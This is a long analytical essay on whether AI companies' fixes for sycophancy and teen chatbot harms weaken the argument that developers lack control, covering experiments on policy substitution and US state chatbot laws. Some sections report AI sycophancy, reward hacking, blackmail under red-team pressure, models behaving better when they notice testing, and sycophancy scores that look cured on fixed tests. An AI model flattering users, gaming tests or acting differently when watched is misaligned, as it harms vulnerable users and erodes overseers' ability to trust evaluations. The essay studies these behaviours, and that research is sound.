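I think this is the best answer to anyone who says that a fix refutes the argument about control, but it has two problems. The first is that Soares and Yudkowsky also treat the slow progress as evidence. One of their headings is "Labs Have Tried and Failed to Stop the Sycophancy", and they say that months of failure under public pressure show companies are not up to the task of alignment. If failure is evidence for that claim, success must be at least slight evidence against it. They can consistently hold the modest estimates of 67% while the harm persists and 47% when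 it falls, but not 89% now and 47% later.

The other problem is that developers do sometimes look for causes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. The company had begun rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. This weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Willison, who had thought OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good engineering report on a service failure. OpenAI said only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination, but NASA's diagnosis was also only a probable one.

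The general cause was also known. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* had found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

OpenAI had a clearer success in 2026 with a less serious problem, after its models began to mention goblins far too often. The company traced the habit to a reward signal that favoured creature metaphors, introduced for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and that the habit had spread to other modes through training. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*,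 so OpenAI had to give its coding tool a written instruction not to talk about goblins.

This is much closer to the Apollo inquiry than Soares and Yudkowsky's account would suggest. Finding a cause should also lower belief that developers lack reliable control by more than making a behaviour rare does. Suppose a developer is 30% likely to trace such a fault if it lacks reliable control and 60% likely if it has it. If the developer traces the fault, someone who was 50% confident that it lacked control should drop to 33%. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that OpenAI found the fault in its training process but still can't explain what happened inside the model. They could add that OpenAI found it only after the goblins had appeared in a product, and that the next model inherited them.

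Retraining can also vary in how thoroughly it removes a fault. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the blogger jnk234 described training a model to be sycophantic and then trying to undo it with a method that teaches from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's behaviour returned almost to normal. But it took only five training steps to make it sycophantic again, compared with more than 50 for the original model, and measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of the habit. A different training method left the faintest trace of those tried. This was one person's experiment on a deliberate fault, so it doesn't show how thorough OpenAI's retraining is. It does show that a model can behave well in tests after either a shallow repair or a fairly thorough one.

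### Ball's case that the system worked

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, sees the same events as a success. In *On AI and Children*, a January 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that lawsuits gave OpenAI powerful reasons to prevent another death: bad publicity, legal costs, the risk that embarrassing documents would come out in court, and possibly enormous damages. OpenAI then introduced the safeguards for minors that Ball would have put in a law. "This is the way the American system is supposed to work," he writes. He still favors a simple law for companies that ignore the threat of lawsuits.

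Ball also says that chatbot-linked suicidal crises and delusions are particularly associated with GPT-4o, and to a lesser extent with competing models from the same period, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2. If he is right, the harm looks like a defect in one generation of products, and the claim that it grows with capability is wrong, at least for chatbots. He suspects that some child safety campaigners are using the issue as an "entry point" for a wider war on AI.

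The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o was very widely used, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than other models. Lawsuits also come months after the harm they concern, four in Raine's case and eight in Setzer's, so a model released last month has had little time to appear in one. Ball needs a rate of harm per user for each model, which nobody outside the companies can calculate.

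Direct tests support part of what he says. *AI induced psychosis*, an investigation posted on the forum LessWrong, found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o with users who seemed delusional. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, didn't go along with their delusions at all. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was "surprisingly sycophantic", although it was newer than the Gemini models on Ball's list. How a model responds to these users seems to depend at least as much on what its developer did as on when it came out.

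Ball's argument about lawsuits is strongest against the idea that companies will never fix the harms they cause. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because lawsuits come after an injury. A company can learn from being sued over a chatbot, but nobody would be left to sue after an accident that killed everyone, and a smaller disaster might still cost more than any company could pay. Ball's account also gives some support to critics who say companies release products too early, since OpenAI added its main protections for teenagers only after it was sued.

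### Improvement by iteration

Some AI safety researchers now think alignment is going well because developers notice and correct their mistakes, a reason similar to Ball's. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argues that models have become better at doing what developers intend even as companies train them harder. He says each release seems to reduce reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, and concludes that developers' existing tools "will probably suffice". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025. It also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

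The most detailed evidence comes from *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He describes a test in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third judges the result. Models released in late 2025 did much better on this test than those released that May. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing after Anthropic added some fairly simple training material.

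This is the kind of evidence Soares and Yudkowsky ask for. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they argue that we learn little from ordinary good behaviour, since a model with strange goals would also behave well in ordinary conditions. They say people should look at how models behave under pressure. Leike looked at this and found improvement. His results cover Anthropic's models and those of a few rivals, and a model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the change.

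Leike doesn't think the problem is solved. He says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read what today's models produce and judge whether it is good. Methods that rely on this judgement may stop working once models do things nobody can follow. His colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, while calling most current models "pretty well aligned". So the researchers disagree less about whether today's fixes work than about how much we can infer from them about systems that people can't judge.

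### Sycophancy in 2026

Garriga-Alonso and Leike mostly discuss cheating, lying and blackmail. Sycophancy is closer to the teen cases, and the 2026 measurements of it are mixed.

Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude for personal advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on practice conversations about relationships. It tested them by giving them the openings of real conversations in which an older Claude had flattered the user, which made it harder for the new models to change course. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved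 on subjects that Anthropic had not targeted.

The improvement on other subjects is the most interesting result, because a fix limited to one subject should not affect others. But advice about a partner and advice about a job are fairly similar, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training material. It also used an earlier Claude model to do the grading.

Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic, then returned to about where they started. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored three generations from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, and the averages were 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01. The second generation includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also did badly in the tests with delusional users. Keough then added an instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and to challenge false premises. Across all the models, this lowered the average from 2.21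 to 1.16, a bigger change than between any two generations.

Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the instruction covers much of what the test measures. A Gemini model also did the scoring, though Keough checked samples against human raters and a Chinese model. Even so, giving a model a few sentences of instruction can apparently change its behaviour more than a year of development does. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compares responses to the same 1,000 prompts sent through public chat interfaces and through the direct connections that software developers use. If a model flatters more through one than the other, part of what users experience comes from something other than its training.

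Keough also found that a pass-or-fail test missed about 94% of mild and moderate sycophancy. A company could therefore remove the replies that would shock a jury, pass its own test, and leave most of the flattery in place.

The strongest reason to distrust falling sycophancy scores comes from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 106 models on everyday choices such as naming a cat or taking a job. It compared a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" Many newer models agreed less, which would look like progress if this were the only test. But when users said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question alone, one version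 of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" and 48 points more when the user had already settled.

These were one-word answers to questions with no right answer, which is very different from a conversation with a suicidal teenager. Parikh can't tell whether companies trained models on questions ending in "right?" or the models picked up the habit some other way. But if companies did train on such questions, he warns, a test with fixed questions "will read as cured" while the same models still give in to a user who phrases things differently. In that case, we should expect a lower score on an old test whether or not developers have reliable control, so the score should change a listener's mind very little.

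## Experiments and polls on whether partial action lowers support for more

News that OpenAI has added parental controls may reassure people, and may change how much they think the government should do. Researchers could measure this by showing some people the advocates' argument followed by news of a fix, and showing others the argument alone. No published experiment appears to have done so.

The closest evidence comes from climate policy and corporate conduct, where researchers have studied for years whether a small step reduces support for a large one. Most of these experiments measure support for laws and taxes, so they are better evidence about policy substitution than about belief backfire.

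### Voluntary action by companies

A company can gain by regulating itself a little to avoid a stricter law. Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million and has a 40% chance of passing, and that $10 million of voluntary safeguards would cut that chance to 30%. These figures are invented, but they show why the safeguards could pay for themselves:

(0.40 − 0.30) × $200 million = $20 million saved on average

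*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models self-regulation as a contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. Without a regulator, being able to regulate itself hurts the firm, because activists can keep up a boycott until it gives in. With one, the firm benefits because it can regulate itself to avoid public rules, and activists boycott to make those rules more likely. A company trying to avoid public rules might well promise parental controls a week after a lawsuit, but so might one trying to prevent another death or limit its damages. The timing therefore reveals little about OpenAI's motives.

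Firms try to signal that they are already solving a problem so that costly regulation looks unnecessary, Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). This only works if people respond to the signal. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voters, activists and government officials do. They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to each group and measured how much regulation it still wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

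This worked even on activists and officials. If people who follow a subject closely can fail to notice that a programme is too modest, advocates of AI laws can't assume that only casual newspaper readers will take parental controls for an adequate response.

One important similarity to the AI case is that the experiment measures support for compulsory rules when companies act voluntarily. But a voluntary pollution programme and a pollution law both reduce pollution, while parental controls do nothing to stop a future AI system from escaping human control. AI companies have also acted unevenly, so the condition that produced the strongest effect in the experiment does not hold.

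*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a Swiss referendum on how companies should behave in other countries. In a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

Common Sense Media's "Unacceptable" rating for ChatGPT for Teens makes the product a less convincing substitute for a law, at least among people who hear about the rating. If OpenAI fixes the faults the testers found, teenagers will be safer, but OpenAI's case against further regulation will also be more persuasive.

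Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Companies' action might make people want a law less, because they think the problem is being managed, or more, because it alerts them to a problem that needs one. The results suggest that announcing a change can increase public support for a law.

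Both results could be right, because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice companies had already adopted. Such a law requires little more of companies that already comply, and it forces their competitors to do the same. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. If the same distinction applies to AI, parental controls could increase support for a law requiring them while reducing support for a law on the most powerful models. Nobody has tested this. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, call this line of research "small but growing".

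### Small policies and large ones

A nudge is a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. In the first of six experiments on nudges, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. They all read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a green nudge, which would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

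The researchers then varied the policies, the wording and the participants. In some versions, everyone decided on both policies and only the order changed. For those versions, the table compares people who decided on the tax first with those who decided on the nudge first.

| Larger policy and nudge | People compared | Support for the larger policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
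|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, in a new experiment | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, with a pension nudge instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, green nudge, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security tax, pension nudge, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
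| Policy school graduates, carbon tax | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Policy school graduates, social security tax | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, green nudge, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

None of the four drops of 8 to 10 points is statistically significant on its own at the usual threshold. Two experiments that spelled out costs made nearly the same comparison, but support dropped 8 points in one and 19 in the other. When the researchers combined the environmental results, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. For a policy that about half of people support, that is a drop of about 15 percentage points. Participants made hypothetical decisions in a survey lasting about five minutes, so the results may exaggerate what happens when people have months to think and hear from both sides.

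The pension nudge is the most important result for AI. Offering people a way to increase their retirement savings didn't change their support for a carbon tax, but a green nudge lowered it because people saw the nudge and the tax as addressing the same problem. So the effect of a fix on support for a broader policy should depend on whether people think the two address the same problem.

Most people probably don't see a teenager's account settings and the control of superintelligence as parts of one problem, but Soares and Miller ask them to. If advocates persuade people that the two are connected, a fix to the settings may lower support for the broader policy more than it otherwise would.

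Support for the larger policy fell even among policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. In most of the experiments, participants rated the nudge at least as effective as the carbon tax, though the researchers say the tax is far more effective. But even people who knew that the tax would do more were less willing to introduce it when a nudge was available. The researchers think a cheap solution tempts people to avoid an expensive one.

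The final experiment tested two remedies. Support for the tax was 60% among people who received no extra information. It was 72% among people told that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, and 73% among people told that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

Advocates could copy the first remedy by saying that parental controls are worth having but don't reduce the danger from more capable systems. This may be harder than it was for the carbon tax. The researchers could tell people that most emissions come from other sources, and no one in the experiment disagreed, whereas a company would dispute the advocates' claim about AI. The claim might also be too strong, because retraining a model does provide some evidence of control.

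### People's own efforts

Small personal efforts can also reduce support for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Roughly four years later, Seth Werfel, a Stanford graduate student, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. Half used a checklist to report what they had done to save energy. The rest received either a description of the campaign without a checklist or no information about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

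*Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (Stanford News, 2017) reported that people who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. If 50% of people would otherwise have supported the tax, a relative fall of 13% would leave 43.5%. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect.

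Werfel published the results in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) and attributed the effect to people thinking that enough progress had been made. One of his other results fits this explanation poorly. People who ticked a box to say that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, although agreeing with a statement saves no energy. The effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, but the results were inconclusive.

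The closest parallel in AI to completing Werfel's long checklist is a parent linking a teenager's account, setting quiet hours, and turning off voice and memory. That parent may then feel that the problem is being handled. But most voters have no teenager at home, and many parents of teenagers will never link an account. Personal effort therefore seems less likely to lower support for further action than news of what a company has done.

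Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a New Zealand survey experiment with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some owners first read a reminder about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which made them less supportive of climate policy for farming. The effect was more likely for climate policy than for biodiversity policy. Like the pension nudge result, this suggests that such effects are mostly confined to policies on the same subject.

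*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. It reduced support only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, treats this loss of support as avoidable and recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

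If who pays also matters for AI policy, advocates should be reassured, since most people would expect AI companies to bear the cost of an AI safety law. A global ban like the one Soares wants might be different, because users could lose products they had hoped to have. The Swiss result also shows that support for rules on business can fall when businesses act first. Companies' own actions may persuade people in a different way than a reminder to recycle does.

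Raimi's advice is harder to apply to AI. Saving electricity at home is a small step towards lower emissions, but it isn't obvious that an alert to a parent is a step towards controlling superintelligence. Retraining a model might be one, if developers learned something from it that also worked on more capable models. Advocates who called parental controls a first step would avoid sounding dismissive, but would also concede that companies are on the right path.

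### Fear of catastrophe and fear of present harms

Experiments on AI have mostly tested the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about different risks.

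According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People already worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes gave bias, misinformation and job loss as examples of present harms in a post quoted by *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In a University of Zurich statement, she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically mean neglecting present ones.

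This is good evidence that people can hold two worries at once, but it doesn't show that fixing a present harm leaves fear of catastrophe unchanged. Hoes and Gilardi gave people an additional reason to worry, whereas a fix removes one. Nobody in their experiments learned that a company had solved a problem, and advocates don't commonly offer the present harms Hoes lists as evidence of an approaching catastrophe.

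*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume that one worry about AI does not crowd out another. But if worries reinforce each other, relief about one may also reduce the others. A person who became more afraid of losing control of AI because of the Raine case might become less afraid once the danger to teenagers seems to have passed. Hoes and Gilardi's finding is compatible with that, and also with relief about one worry having no effect on the others.

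The experiments also measured individuals, who can care about any number of issues at once, while newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time. The 2026 review similarly says the finding leaves open who sets the agenda, who gets funding and what regulators attend to.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need four groups of people, all of whom would read about a teenager's death. Two groups would also read the argument that the death shows developers can't control their models. One of those two groups, and one of the other two, would then read that the company had introduced effective safeguards. At the end, everyone would say whether they were very concerned about losing control of AI and whether they supported a law on the most powerful models.

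The results might look like this, with invented percentages for people who are very concerned:

| | No news of a fix | News of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Death only | 40% | 39% |
| Death and the argument about control | 50% | 43% |

In this example, the fix reduces concern by 7 points among people who heard the argument and by 1 point among those who didn't. A company could fairly say that its safeguards had undone most of the argument's effect. But after the fix, concern is still higher among people who heard the argument, at 43% compared with 39%. For the purpose of deciding whether to use the argument, it would backfire only if the bottom-right figure fell below 39%.

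Many of the experiments on climate and corporate conduct show that people who see a small measure support a large one less than people who don't see it. These experiments can measure how much the fix lowers support, but they can't test whether connecting the two issues was a mistake, because they have no comparison group that never heard why the issues were connected. The pension nudge experiment comes closest because it compares a related fix with an unrelated one, but the researchers did not try to persuade anyone that pensions and carbon emissions were the same problem.

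The test is affordable. Researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group, or roughly 9,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 43% and 39%. That is slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should also vary how the advocate puts the argument. Concern should fall less after the fix among people who were told that companies will probably fix this fault and the deeper problem will remain. The researchers should question the same people again a month later, because an effect that fades within minutes would matter little to a campaign.

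### Polls before and after the fixes

Polls can show whether concern fell after companies acted, although, unlike experiments, they can't assign people to hear an argument. A useful series of polls would repeat two questions in the same words, one about children's safety with chatbots and one about losing control of AI. If concern about children fell after the safeguards and concern about control didn't, that would be evidence against belief backfire. If both fell, backfire would be one of several possible explanations, since a general improvement in how people feel about AI could produce the same result.

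Neither question would measure attention well. To detect attention backfire, a pollster would have to ask people to name the most important problems in their own words and count how many mention AI.

Even a well-designed series of polls could easily miss the effect. Suppose a third of adults hear about new safeguards and the news lowers concern among them by 6 points, so that concern in the whole population falls by 2 points. If two polls each interview 1,000 people and about half are concerned, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.4 points either way. Each poll would need about 4,800 people to bring that margin down to 2 points, and more once the pollster weights the sample to match the population.

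Timing also makes it harder to tell from polls how the safeguards affected people's fears about AI. Polls from September 2025 to June 2026 could in principle show a response to parental controls and age prediction. But ChatGPT for Teens, the most comprehensive set of safeguards, launched in August 2026, a month after news that AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools over many steps) had broken into another company's systems. If a September 2026 poll found more fear of losing control of AI, the break-ins could be the reason. If it found no change, the safeguards could have reduced fear about as much as the break-ins increased it.

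NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will have the same difficulty if it includes a question about AI. It will also cover only people who voted, so researchers can't compare it directly with earlier polls of all adults. It could show how worried voters are in November, but researchers could tell whether the safeguards reduced that worry only if someone had asked similar voters the same question before the safeguards arrived.

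## What legislatures did after the fixes

Soon after OpenAI promised parental controls in 2025, Anton Leicht argued in *AI & Child Safety* that politicians act on AI when it affects something voters already care about, and that few things move voters like harm to children. He expected companies to offer age checks and parental controls in the hope of ending the pressure to regulate them. He predicted that legislators would be tempted to write those offers into law, and that a rare chance to pass broader rules on advanced AI would produce little more than a children's mode.

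Leicht thought such laws would protect few children. Teenagers lie about their age, open new accounts or talk their parents into giving them an adult one. But he expected them to be very effective at shifting blame away from companies. After the next death, a company could say that it had checked ages as the law required, and that the child, the parents or the school had got around the check.

Leicht mainly predicted policy substitution. He also expected some attention backfire, because each narrow fix would obscure what he saw as the wider problem of how very persuasive AI systems treat the people who rely on them. He assumed that the United States would eventually need a federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

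Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* makes a more hopeful case. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares AI models to children's car seats, which have to be tested. He thinks everyone would benefit if companies had to look for the harm their products do, and that the same kind of testing might catch dangers such as loss of human control. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, points out that adults are as vulnerable to manipulation as children, so rules on chatbot design would protect adults too. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is more cautious. He would like one federal system of transparency and audits that includes risks to children, and worries that separate laws for separate risks will leave gaps.

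Leicht would welcome the laws Weiss describes but doubted that legislators would pass them. A law about age checks doesn't regulate the model itself, but a state that makes companies test a model before release could later ask them to test it for other dangers.

### California's two chatbot bills

California's Senate passed SB 243, a bill regulating chatbots, by 28 votes to 4 in June 2025, before the Raines sued. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, that version would have banned chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, required them to disclose that they aren't human, and made companies report each year on users' suicidal thoughts.

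A second bill, AB 1064, was much stricter. It would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. According to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that outcry over the teen cases helped it win votes from both parties. Technology trade groups at first opposed both bills, but after winning concessions on SB 243, several supported it as the alternative to AB 1064. In October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying it was so broad that it could end up banning minors from using these products altogether.

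This is the clearest case of policy substitution in any state. The industry backed the weaker bill as an alternative to AB 1064, and the weaker bill became law. But both bills were about children. The part of AB 1064 closest to the alignment problem was a rule against sycophancy, which restricted compan

 chatbots that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy. One trade group objected that such standards were subjective and would invite lawsuits. AB 1064 would originally have required safety audits too, but legislators weakened the bill before it reached Newsom.

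That same autumn, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So California passed a narrow law on children and a law on catastrophic risk within weeks of each other, while a more ambitious bill on children failed. SB 53 requires less than SB 1047, the broad AI safety bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024. But that veto came a month before Megan Garcia filed her suit, so the teen cases can't explain it.

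Political support for regulating AI also continued after SB 243. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later backed a ballot measure on children's AI safety. In September 2026, less than a year after Newsom signed SB 243, California adopted a law that requires companies to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. OpenAI's role in the ballot measure fits Leicht's suspicion that the company would try to shape the rules, but the audits are closer to what Weiss wanted than to the age checks Leicht feared.

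How much the audits help with catastrophic risk will depend on what the auditors learn to do. Checking how a chatbot answers a suicidal 14-year-old reveals little about whether a more capable system would try to escape its developer's control. Still, a state that already has auditors, and companies used to letting them in, would find it easier to require other tests later.

### The chatbot bills of 2026

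Outside California, the chatbot bills of early 2026 look more like what Leicht predicted. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law Oregon had just passed. The bills shared the law's structure but added exceptions that favoured companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive ones let only the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

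Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance and wanted a different bill in Hawaii, feared that such laws would leave legislators feeling that "they fixed the problem" while minors remained unprotected. If he is right, a weak law on children could block a stronger one, as happened in California.

By September, legislators, lawyers and campaigners had told NPR that chatbot bills in at least 10 states shared similar language (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026). The article focuses on Colorado, where Cynthia Montoya asked legislators to make chatbots safer for minors. Her daughter Juliana had died by suicide in 2023, aged 13, after using chatbots made by Character.AI. Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the resulting bill, told Montoya she could give input. She then heard nothing from his office for weeks, and the bill appeared in February without any contribution from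 her.

A person with knowledge of the matter told NPR that Google had worked on the bill with the non-profit Healthier Colorado. A Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor it. Montoya said the bill's Republican co-sponsor told her that a technology lobbyist had also approached him, but he wouldn't name the company.

The final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines, those designed mainly for developers or researchers, and those marketed for business productivity. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a non-profit that campaigns on tech policy, thinks the makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could use these exemptions to argue that the law doesn't apply to them. Google could do the same with Gemini because Gemini is linked to search. Camacho says he had to protect ordinary commercial uses and wanted to stop chatbots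 from forming intimate relationships with children.

The evidence that Google helped draft Colorado's bill is weaker than NPR's headline suggests. Two of the three accounts come from anonymous sources, and the third is second-hand and doesn't name Google. But Google openly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. An executive of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill, but that Google was consistent about the provisions it wanted. If Google asked for the same provisions in every state, that could explain much of the similarity between the bills, regardless of who wrote them.

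Leicht was right that companies would try to shape these laws, but he seems to have been wrong about what they would ask for. He expected them to want laws requiring the age checks and parental controls they were already building, but in Hawaii the Chamber of Progress complained that the bill might force companies to verify ages. A company also benefits more from an exemption than from a rule it already follows, because an exemption reduces the obligations a court can enforce against it.

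His prediction about blame has been more accurate. In Hawaii's bill, some duties applied only when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 could lose those protections, and the company could tell a court that the child had lied. Such a rule also gives companies a reason not to look hard for minors. It might not excuse ChatGPT's failure to restrict testers who said they were 13, because a court could decide that the company knew they were minors. Colorado's law gives companies another defence because it requires only "technically feasible measures" to keep certain content from users they know are minors. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, objects that companies will decide for themselves what is feasible.

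Lawsuits and legislation have continued despite companies' narrow fixes. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms. In October 2026, a year after OpenAI introduced parental controls, New York passed a law on companion chatbots and eight states sued OpenAI. Companies may still be able to cite their safeguards in court.

### Utah's attempt to do both

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, tried to address risks to children and frontier risks in one bill. His *AI Transparency Act* (HB 286) would have required developers to publish a public safety plan and a child protection plan.

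The bill would have applied to developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These larger developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. They would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office, and whistleblowers could have sued.

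A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia describes this as withdrawing the bill.

Utah doesn't fit either prediction well. Both plans failed, whereas Leicht might have expected legislators to keep the child protection plan and drop the frontier one. Combining them in one bill didn't save the frontier plan, and the child protection plan might have passed by itself. The White House probably had no objection to the child protection plan, since a month after its letter it published a framework for federal AI law that would leave states free to enforce general laws protecting children.

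In June, Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator. He plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

The White House put pressure on other states too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The threat influenced Virginia legislators' decision to hold back on AI bills that session, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). This kind of pressure can explain why a frontier bill fails in a state, even if no children's law took its place.

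### Why federal proposals spare children's laws

The broadband threat is part of a larger campaign for preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. Child safety groups had joined governors, consumer advocates and members of both parties in opposing the ban, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. They warned that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had replaced them.

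Anyone trying again to preempt state AI laws had an obvious reason to leave children's laws alone. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House framework of March 2026 spared general child-protection laws and recommended age checks and a duty on companies to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. By contrast, a 2025 House draft of the Kids Online Safety Act would have barred states from making or enforcing related laws, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

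In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn led Republican talks on a more direct exchange, which would combine preemption of some state AI laws with a package that could include the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to make app stores check ages. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, House Republican leaders had also considered attaching preemption to children's bills after twice failing to pass it as part of unrelated legislation.

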